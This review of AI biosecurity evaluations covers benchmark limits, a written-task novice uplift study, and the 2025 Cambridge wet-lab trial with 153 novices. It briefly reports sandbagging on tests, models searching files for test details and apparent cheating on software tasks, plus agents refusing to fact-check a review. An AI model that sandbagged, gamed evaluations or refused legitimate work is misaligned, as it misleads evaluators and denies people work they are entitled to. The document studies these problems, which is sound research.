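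SecureBio develops tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but the difference in cost is real. SecureBio compares tests to laboratory-dish experiments in drug development, which come between theory and clinical trials. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because regulators generally wait for clinical trials before approving a drug, whereas companies release models without waiting for a comparable study.

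A study's place in the ranking does not guarantee its quality, so a carefully designed benchmark may be better evidence than a poorly designed trial. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote. Ho and Berg note that even a larger trial may exaggerate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it by giving participants less time than a determined attacker would take.

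### How scores mislead

The most common reason a score is too low is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it could. Its performance may depend on the instructions, tools such as web search, or extra training in the subject. A motivated user may find a better method than the testers did, so SecureBio usually treats a score as a lower bound on ability.

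SecureBio's own results show how much a score can vary. In April 2026 it reported 53.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology. In June it described GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. Either OpenAI had improved GPT-5.5 before release or SecureBio had run the test differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) addresses one source of variation by plotting performance against the amount of reasoning a model does, so readers can see whether the score was still rising at the largest amount tested.

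A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Better instructions would not necessarily prevent this, and SecureBio says nobody has conclusively solved the problem. Developers also have an incentive to keep scores down when a high score would trigger costly safeguards. SecureBio connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Schools that teach to an exam usually push scores above students' real understanding. A company might instead train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while the underlying abilities continued to grow.

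Scores can also be too high if questions and answers leak into the training text, because a model can memorise them. Test-makers guard against this by keeping some questions private and by adding a unique string of characters to test files, so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training text. SecureBio keeps the whole pathogen test private, which also prevents the material from helping an attacker. But this means fewer outside experts can check whether the questions are sound.

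Models may also reason about how they will be marked. When Reflection AI gave open-weight models a set of computer-based biology tasks, several discussed the likely marking criteria, and some, including Beam, searched their available files for information about the test. The searches found nothing useful, and GLM-5.2, one of the most successful models on one task, hardly discussed the marking, so this behaviour does not seem to explain the scores. On software tasks, however, METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and handled apparent cheating.

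Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg found that companies' tests barely covered two parts of weapons development, hands-on skill and access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. They still saw a danger, since some practical know-how can be put into words and many people already work in well-equipped laboratories. But both omissions limit how much a written test can show about a beginner working alone.

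Usefulness may not rise steadily with scores. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, whose scores had been rising steadily for some time, but which spread rapidly only once they became reliable enough for everyday work. A few more points on a biology test might likewise make no practical difference, or might take a model past the level at which people can depend on it, and nobody knows where that level is.

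### Why a low score is better evidence

Despite these problems, tests remain particularly useful for ruling out a danger. Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little danger, but they consider a high score highly ambiguous.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could substantially help a beginner. Suppose also that 98% of models with that ability would beat the experts on a test, and that 50% of models without it would too. If the new model fails to beat the experts, the chance that it has the dangerous ability falls from 20% to about 1%. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 33%.

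The test becomes less useful as ordinary models improve. If 95% of models without the dangerous ability also beat the experts, a high score raises the estimated chance that a model has the ability only from 20% to 20.5%. Using the experts' score as a warning line in 2026 has roughly this problem. When all 13 models in a comparison score above it, passing it no longer identifies the ones that need closer attention.

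A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers would have detected that ability. In the original example, if weak elicitation caused 30% of dangerous models to score low, rather than 2%, a model with a low score would have a 13% chance of being dangerous, not 1%. SecureBio considers mistaken reassurance much worse than a false alarm, so it wants evidence of proper elicitation before anyone relies on a low score. The test must also require only what an attacker would need. A model that failed the virology test because it could not read images might still help someone who described a result in words.

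Existing knowledge tests can no longer provide that reassurance for the leading models. Ho and Berg had reached a similar position by June 2025. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought the possibility was too plausible to dismiss. They gave the most weight to the virology test, though they remained sceptical that any multiple-choice test could show whether a model really helps people.

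*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of research on the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Safeguards account for part of that gap. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests with OpenAI's filters off, so the scores measure the model's knowledge rather than what the public can get from it. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. Turner tried to have AI agents fact-check the review, but nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished by hand.

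SecureBio proposes using human studies to calibrate tests. Researchers would record how participants in a laboratory trial used a model and where its advice helped or failed, then look for test questions that predicted those outcomes. SecureBio calls such questions "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will protect someone. If the relationship held for later models, developers could estimate those models' effect on people without repeating the trial each time. Establishing the relationship would first require trials large enough to detect a difference between people with a model and people without one.

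## Novices with AI on written biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of how well novices do on biology benchmarks with help from AI models. The team came from SecureBio, two universities and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The novices did much better with models than with only the internet, though they still got most questions wrong.

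### The participants and their tasks

Zhang and colleagues counted the study's 57 participants as novices because they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came mostly from outside science, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and creative writing. Over two months, the participants answered multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without models. This design compares each person's performance with and without models, so a few especially able participants could not skew the result towards either condition.

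The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They took the long design and coding tasks, usually one each, and worked under only one of the two conditions.

| Task set | Tasks used | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours |
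| World-Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. ABC-Bench consists of coding tasks, such as writing instructions for simulated laboratory equipment. Long-Form Virology is a six-part design exercise.

Participants in the model condition could use several models at once and compare their answers. Their options included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. Participants in the internet-only condition used ordinary search and avoided its AI summaries. Everyone submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. Scores rose over time on most of the task sets in the model condition but barely changed in the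 internet-only condition.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which differs from a ratio of scores. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. If *p₁* is the chance with a model and *p₀* the chance without one, then

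odds ratio = [*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] ÷ [*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)]

Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%, in line with the "over 17%" in the paper. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often. From the same 5% baseline, the ends of the confidence interval give success rates of 12% and 27%.

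Even a plain ratio of scores can mislead when the starting score is low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, or roughly 3 and 17 correct answers out of 60. The score with models was 5.4 times as high, a gain of 22.6 percentage points. On the pathogen test, the score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, which is 4 times as high but a larger gain of 30.9 points. The virology ratio is larger because novices started from a lower score, partly due to SecureBio's web-search filter.

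A ratio also doesn't show how often people still fail. Suppose a job required solving three such problems in a row, and one wrong answer ended it. At the virology scores, the chance of success would be about 160 times higher with a model, but still only 2%. Real work usually allows second attempts, so this doesn't estimate what a novice could achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a participant would have to change to reach the correct answer. People with models were closer at every checkpoint, so the gains don't depend on the all-or-nothing marking. The largest gain was on one of the ABC-Bench coding tasks, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another of these tasks, both groups scored zero.

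### The comparison with experts

Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline, including virology (27.7% against 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% against 31%). Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question. The experts had at most a third of that time and worked without language models. An expert with a model and 90 minutes might well have beaten both groups.

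The margins over experts are also small for the number of questions. If the virology score of novices with models is based on 60 independent answers, one per question, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 39%, which includes the experts' score. By the same rough calculation, the gap between novices with and without models is well beyond what chance would explain. The evidence that models helped novices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that novices with models overtook experts. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, went further in its summary of the study and suggested that a few hours with a model can sometimes approximate years of studying biology. That may be true of scores on written questions, but the study did not measure what else people learn in those years.

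### Models alone did better than their users

On most of the task sets with data, the best model alone outscored novices who had help from models. Models alone scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. In virology, the novices scored 27.7% even though they could use o3, which had scored 43.8% by itself on the full test.

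Zhang and colleagues think the novices trusted the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to do better. The researchers used a language model to classify participants' notes. Most described checking what a model had said, and about half expressed doubt over which model to believe. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and searched the web to settle it. Checking like this is sensible, but a beginner can lose marks by misreading a technical paper and replacing a correct answer.

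Part of the gap arises because the researchers could identify the best model after marking the answers, whereas a participant had to choose one beforehand without knowing the subject. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored almost the same as the average model (41.3% against 41.1%), which is about what someone would score on average by picking a model at random and copying its answers.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people contribute more on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin, because 27.8% is what five correct answers out of 18 would give, and four would give 22.2%, barely above the model's score. Some participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online.

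A model's benchmark score may therefore overstate the help a novice gets from it today. But uplift could rise above the measured level, even with the same models, if novices learn to use them better.

Simply trusting the model would be a poor strategy outside a test. Participants who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without them. They lost a mark for a confident mistake, but a similar mistake in a laboratory could waste weeks of work, and a novice might not know which step had gone wrong.

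### How far the results can be trusted

Ten people produced the novice results for six of the eight task sets. Asking them more questions makes their own scores more precise but does little to show how other beginners would do. They may also have been better than most beginners at using models, because some participants had experience evaluating models or writing instructions for them. One participant's notes mention past wet-lab work, which doesn't fit the label "novice" well. The coding tasks involved more people, but only about 15 for each task, so a comparison typically had seven or eight in each group.

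Participants knew whether they had a language model, since no convincing placebo exists, and those who expected models to help may have made less effort without them. Most of those answering written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop after half an hour without progress. This gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but also little reason to persist with a difficult search. The internet-only scores may therefore understate what a determined person could find.

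Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the study, and Zhang and colleagues added it to the models participants could choose from. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. The age of the study's models matters more now, because models released in 2026 have scored higher on several of the same tests.

Some LAB-Bench questions were online too. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early, but continued with LAB-Bench because few of its questions could be found. They asked participants not to look at the answers. Leaked answers would not clearly favour either condition, since both had access to the web, but they make the absolute scores on the two benchmarks less reliable.

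Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models made no significant difference. Novices averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given every novice the published paper the task was based on and time to study it. They think this meant novices had to read the right research rather than find it, which left less for a model to add. If so, models may help beginners largely by finding and explaining the right source.

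A single task isn't enough to establish that. Long-Form Virology was also the longest task, so models might help less with long projects, although the large gain on a five-hour coding task is evidence against this. The researchers also accidentally left part of the question out of the participants' instructions. Both groups of novices received the same instructions, so the mistake mainly affects comparisons with models working alone.

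Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining the information they needed despite safeguards. This figure counts people whose notes did not mention such difficulty, which is weaker evidence than a direct survey answer. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. The objection is fair for general laboratory questions but less so for the pathogen test, because Claude Opus 4 had refused to answer most of the test's questions.

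### Other trials of written work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found a similar effect. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts who used models to write virology protocols had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. This is another odds ratio, so the success rate with a model depends on the success rate without one. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with a model. If half had succeeded, about 82% would have with a model. AISI also had some AI-generated protocols tested in a wet lab to check that its scoring reflected what would work.

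Amazon's researchers found no such benefit in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attacks, 139 of them in biology. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones had been written with a model's help. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Specialists still rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of biology cases, which suggests that good instruction does not necessarily produce a much better plan.

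The Amazon study's result is compatible with the one from Scale AI and SecureBio. The Amazon participants used a single unreleased model, and those working on biology had taken at least one relevant course. A plan also combines many decisions, so help with one technical problem may hardly change its overall rating. The test was also strict enough that a moderate benefit could fail it, so "no material uplift" does not mean the model gave no help.

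In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a smaller trial in which 20 people wrote plans using either its own model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it compared the models with each other and not with the internet. Both models could have helped a great deal and still produced this result.

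### From written answers to laboratory work

The Scale AI and SecureBio study adds direct evidence that people without training can get specialist knowledge from a model. This partly answers the objection that only an expert could use such a tool. But experts had written the participants' questions, which described the problem and often listed the possible answers. A beginner working alone would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, then work out which details mattered and describe them to the model.

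The participants also never had to carry out the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares their gains with the results of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices did not benefit significantly from models, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, agrees but describes a case neither study tested, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would then offer much less protection, and safety would depend more on whether the laboratory checked what it was asked to do.

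## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, teaching themselves standard techniques in molecular biology. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, wanted to know whether models that answer questions about laboratory work also help people do it. About 5% of the people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed an effect even if models nearly doubled the success rate.

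### Participants and tasks

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people around Boston through universities, social media and community events. They accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. The participants were new to laboratory work but not to science, unlike most of the ten people who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues.

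Everyone received four hours of general training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group without them.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, so participants may have received help that the public would not get. The internet group could search, watch videos, and read textbooks and forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools. They also blocked email and messaging for both groups so nobody could ask an expert. Four people in the internet group later reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

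The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five standard skills: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and quantifying RNA. Hong and colleagues called the middle three the core sequence because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as time allowed. For safety, the tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so nobody carried out the whole process.

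These conditions were easier in some ways than those an attacker would face, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the researchers had simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. They were harder in other ways, since participants had only four hours a day and agreed not to study the techniques between sessions. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing the two groups, but not for estimating how many novices could make a virus.

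### Precautions against bias

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants started, so they could not later switch to one that gave a more striking result. They registered the detailed statistical plan during the trial, before they knew who had used models. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together, so the staff who tested them could not tell which group a sample came from. Participants knew their own group, as in the study of written tasks.

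After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus because the limited supplies they had provided made the original standard too demanding. They did so before learning who had used models, so they could not have known which group would benefit.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have an interest in the trial's result. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The registered plan and blinded testing would also have made it difficult for anyone to influence the main result.

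### Why the main result settles so little

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). These figures count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, four of 64 in the AI group and five of 64 in the internet group completed the sequence.

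One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. From pilot work, they estimated that 18.8% would complete the core sequence with the internet and 40.4% with models. Their estimates were about right for growing cells but far too high for the other two core tasks. In the internet group, they expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA, but only 18% did, and they expected 42% to succeed at producing the virus, but only 12% did.

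These low rates left the trial with little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference. That is 17% of the group, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Ten successes, twice the internet group's number, would not have been significant.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

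A standard formula shows how large a trial would have to be to do better. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

where *p₀* is the success rate without models and *p₁* is the rate with them. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. At the rates the researchers expected, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, it gives nearly 350.

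### Signs of a modest benefit

People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

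The largest gap was in growing cells, the most basic of the core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

The benefit is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the P-values suggest. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement, and conventional two-sided tests would roughly double both values. Unlike OpenAI in January 2024, they didn't correct for testing several outcomes, reasoning that each task involved a different skill. A person's ability also seemed to matter about as much as access to a model. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had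 nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells, and the group with access to a model had about 1.8 times the odds of the group without it.

The AI group lost its lead in the core sequence mainly because of DNA assembly. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without them, but only four of the fourteen completed the whole sequence, while five of the nine did. These numbers are too small to show that models made anyone worse at assembling DNA, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later found that the models had often given wrong advice.

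The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of DNA assembly. These 22 results are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and the same people worked on every task. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

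Getting further without finishing may still matter, because a person who has worked out how to begin and obtained the right supplies might succeed with a few more weeks. The trial ended too soon to show whether the AI group's progress would have led to more completions.

### What the pooled estimate excludes

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the registered outcome. Their statistical model assumes that the effect of AI varies between tasks around a common average, so each task's result also affects the estimates for the others. For a typical task, they estimated that people with AI models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%.

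For the core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The direct comparison of four successes with five had given 0.79, which suggested slight harm. The estimate changed direction because the method also used the better results for growing cells and producing the virus. This is sensible if help with one laboratory task usually comes with help on others. If models were good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at planning DNA assembly, the pooled figure would overstate their usefulness for the whole sequence.

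The upper end of the interval for a typical task is fairly good evidence against a large average effect. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the true ratio is above 2.62, so a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. Both a doubling and no effect are well within the interval. For the core sequence, applying the interval to the internet group's 6.6% success rate gives a rate with models of about 4.5% to 15.5%.

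The ratio of 1.42 also can't be compared directly with the 4.16 from the study of written tasks, because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. Ratios of success rates have a ceiling. Since 55% of the internet group grew cells, even a 100% success rate in the AI group would have been only 1.8 times as high. Odds ratios don't have this limit. The odds ratio for growing cells was about 1.8, less than half the figure for written tasks. The tasks and participants differed too, but the comparison fits the view that a model's help with written answers carries over only partly to laboratory work.

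All these estimates are also averages, so a few people could have gained much more than the estimates suggest. A developer worried about misuse may care more about those people than about the typical undergraduate. The researchers looked for groups that benefited more, such as people with more experience of language models, and found none. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

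### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Each attempted a common three-day laboratory procedure.

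Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. If o1 had made no difference, chance would still have produced a first-attempt gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Experts also briefly helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap on the second attempt.

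The pilot was more useful for showing how people and models work together. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and mostly relied on its written instructions. They also often got instructions to press red buttons that did not exist on the equipment. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve that problem, though some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

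Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test should use a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core sequence came close to this, which made a moderate benefit from AI hard to detect, although a huge one would have been obvious. The Los Alamos researchers also recommended measuring progress at several points, so that a study yields information even when few people finish. Active Site's more informative results came from such measurements.

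They also argued that such studies should not rely on tests of statistical significance, because people's abilities and motivation vary too much. That is reasonable for a study of ten people. But researchers who want to know whether a model increases the number of people who succeed still need to distinguish its effect from chance, and the most reliable way to do that is to randomly assign enough people.

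### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They comprised 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for completing the core sequence:

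| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, largely because they overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks with any tools. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a proportionally smaller increase than the doubling that superforecasters predicted. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

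Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results of the trial. Nine raised their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 26 lowered them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The post's opening summary says that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but only 40% (26 of 65) did.

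A small change in the forecasts seems about right. The trial gave quite good evidence that novices rarely succeed in these conditions, since only nine of 153 did, but much weaker evidence about how much the models helped. The forecasters' definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which may have little to do with novices using AI. Their answers moved closer together in the second survey, but the trial may not be the only reason, because they had seen one another's predictions before answering again.

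The forecasters expected that their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a trial showed 25% of people succeeding with models and 5% without them. Most did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so the forecasters may now have overcorrected.

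### What trials cost and how long they take

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, drew lessons from it in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are still cheaper per model because developers can reuse them, but Righetti argues that they lose much of their value because models now beat experts on most of them within months.

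Time was a greater difficulty, because the trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had moved on to newer models.

Righetti therefore proposes running trials alongside model releases, perhaps twice a year. Each would test several models and show whether the benchmarks that companies use between trials still predict laboratory performance. Groups of companies or government institutes could pay for them. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward.

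This plan works only if a company can correct a mistake after release. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem, but no developer can recall model files that people have downloaded. Righetti accepts this limit and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

If two trials a year each had about 150 participants and the core sequence remained as difficult, each trial would probably miss a doubling of the success rate. A trial with the roughly 700 participants needed to detect a doubling reliably would cost almost $9 million at the first trial's average of about $12,400 per person. The actual cost should be lower, because fixed costs don't rise with the number of participants. Researchers could also give participants more time, or use a stage that more of them reach as the main outcome. But an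 easier outcome would provide weaker evidence about whether anyone could finish the work.

Righetti thinks trials with trained biologists will be even harder to run. Experts are more difficult to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when people are designing something new rather than following an established method. Yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that trained people may have more to gain from AI, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers, and the 2025 trial offers little evidence about them because it tested novices.

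### Trials with newer models

Active Site returned to the laboratory in 2026. It advertised part-time work as a *Research Protocol Technician* for people with minimal experience of biology, on an eight-week project from 26 June to 21 August. It also advertised another eight-week round from 24 September to 20 November. In an advertisement for humanities graduates, Active Site told applicants that they would work "with or without an AI" throughout and could use ordinary internet search either way. Humanities graduates would be closer to the untrained person described in companies' threshold policies than the science undergraduates who made up most of the first trial.

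Active Site had not published results from this work by early December 2026. Reflection AI ran a small trial of novices that involved no laboratory work, and said in November that it was in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. The best published laboratory evidence on novices therefore still comes from tests of mid-2025 models.

The new data may also help with the problem of timing. On MATS's *Active Site* page, which recruits fellows for a research training programme, Active Site proposes building a computer simulation of a laboratory study from records of what real participants did. A user or an AI agent would choose each step and receive the outcome that similar participants had in real life. Researchers could run the simulation on each new model and use the results to decide which hypotheses to test in a physical laboratory. They would first have to check the simulation's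 predictions against real experiments.

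## Why the AI group did no better: wrong advice or lack of hands-on skill

In the 2025 trial, novices with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Some people saw this as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a model cannot pass on in text. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough to help. If bad advice held participants back, newer models may already have removed much of the problem, but a better model might change little if participants lacked hands-on skill.

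The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, so the models may have helped more than the main result suggests. But they seemed to help least with assembling DNA, the task on which the AI group did slightly worse. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of what went wrong in that task.

### What participants tried

Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' conversations with models and reconstructed what each person had done. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection and pick a suitable method. This required no manual skill because they could do it entirely at a computer, and the researchers expected models to be particularly useful for it.

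Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial's original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, or 21% of the 56. On those figures, lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were correct. Someone unsure which item was right could request several, so the requests don't show which one they used. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

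| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, so these 31 could not have succeeded however skilled they were. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the original rate.

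Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench could be "as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. The 29 who found the right plan may have been more capable or careful, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. If the other 31 would all have failed anyway, the rate for the whole group would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The true figure probably lies between 20% and 41%, although 41% isn't a strict maximum. It is based on only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

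The new count is consistent with both explanations. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 ended with a plan that could not work and 17 with one that could. Some of the 17 may have lacked hands-on skill, and others may have run out of time. The original figures had suggested that 44 people had the right materials but failed in the lab.

### How much the models were to blame

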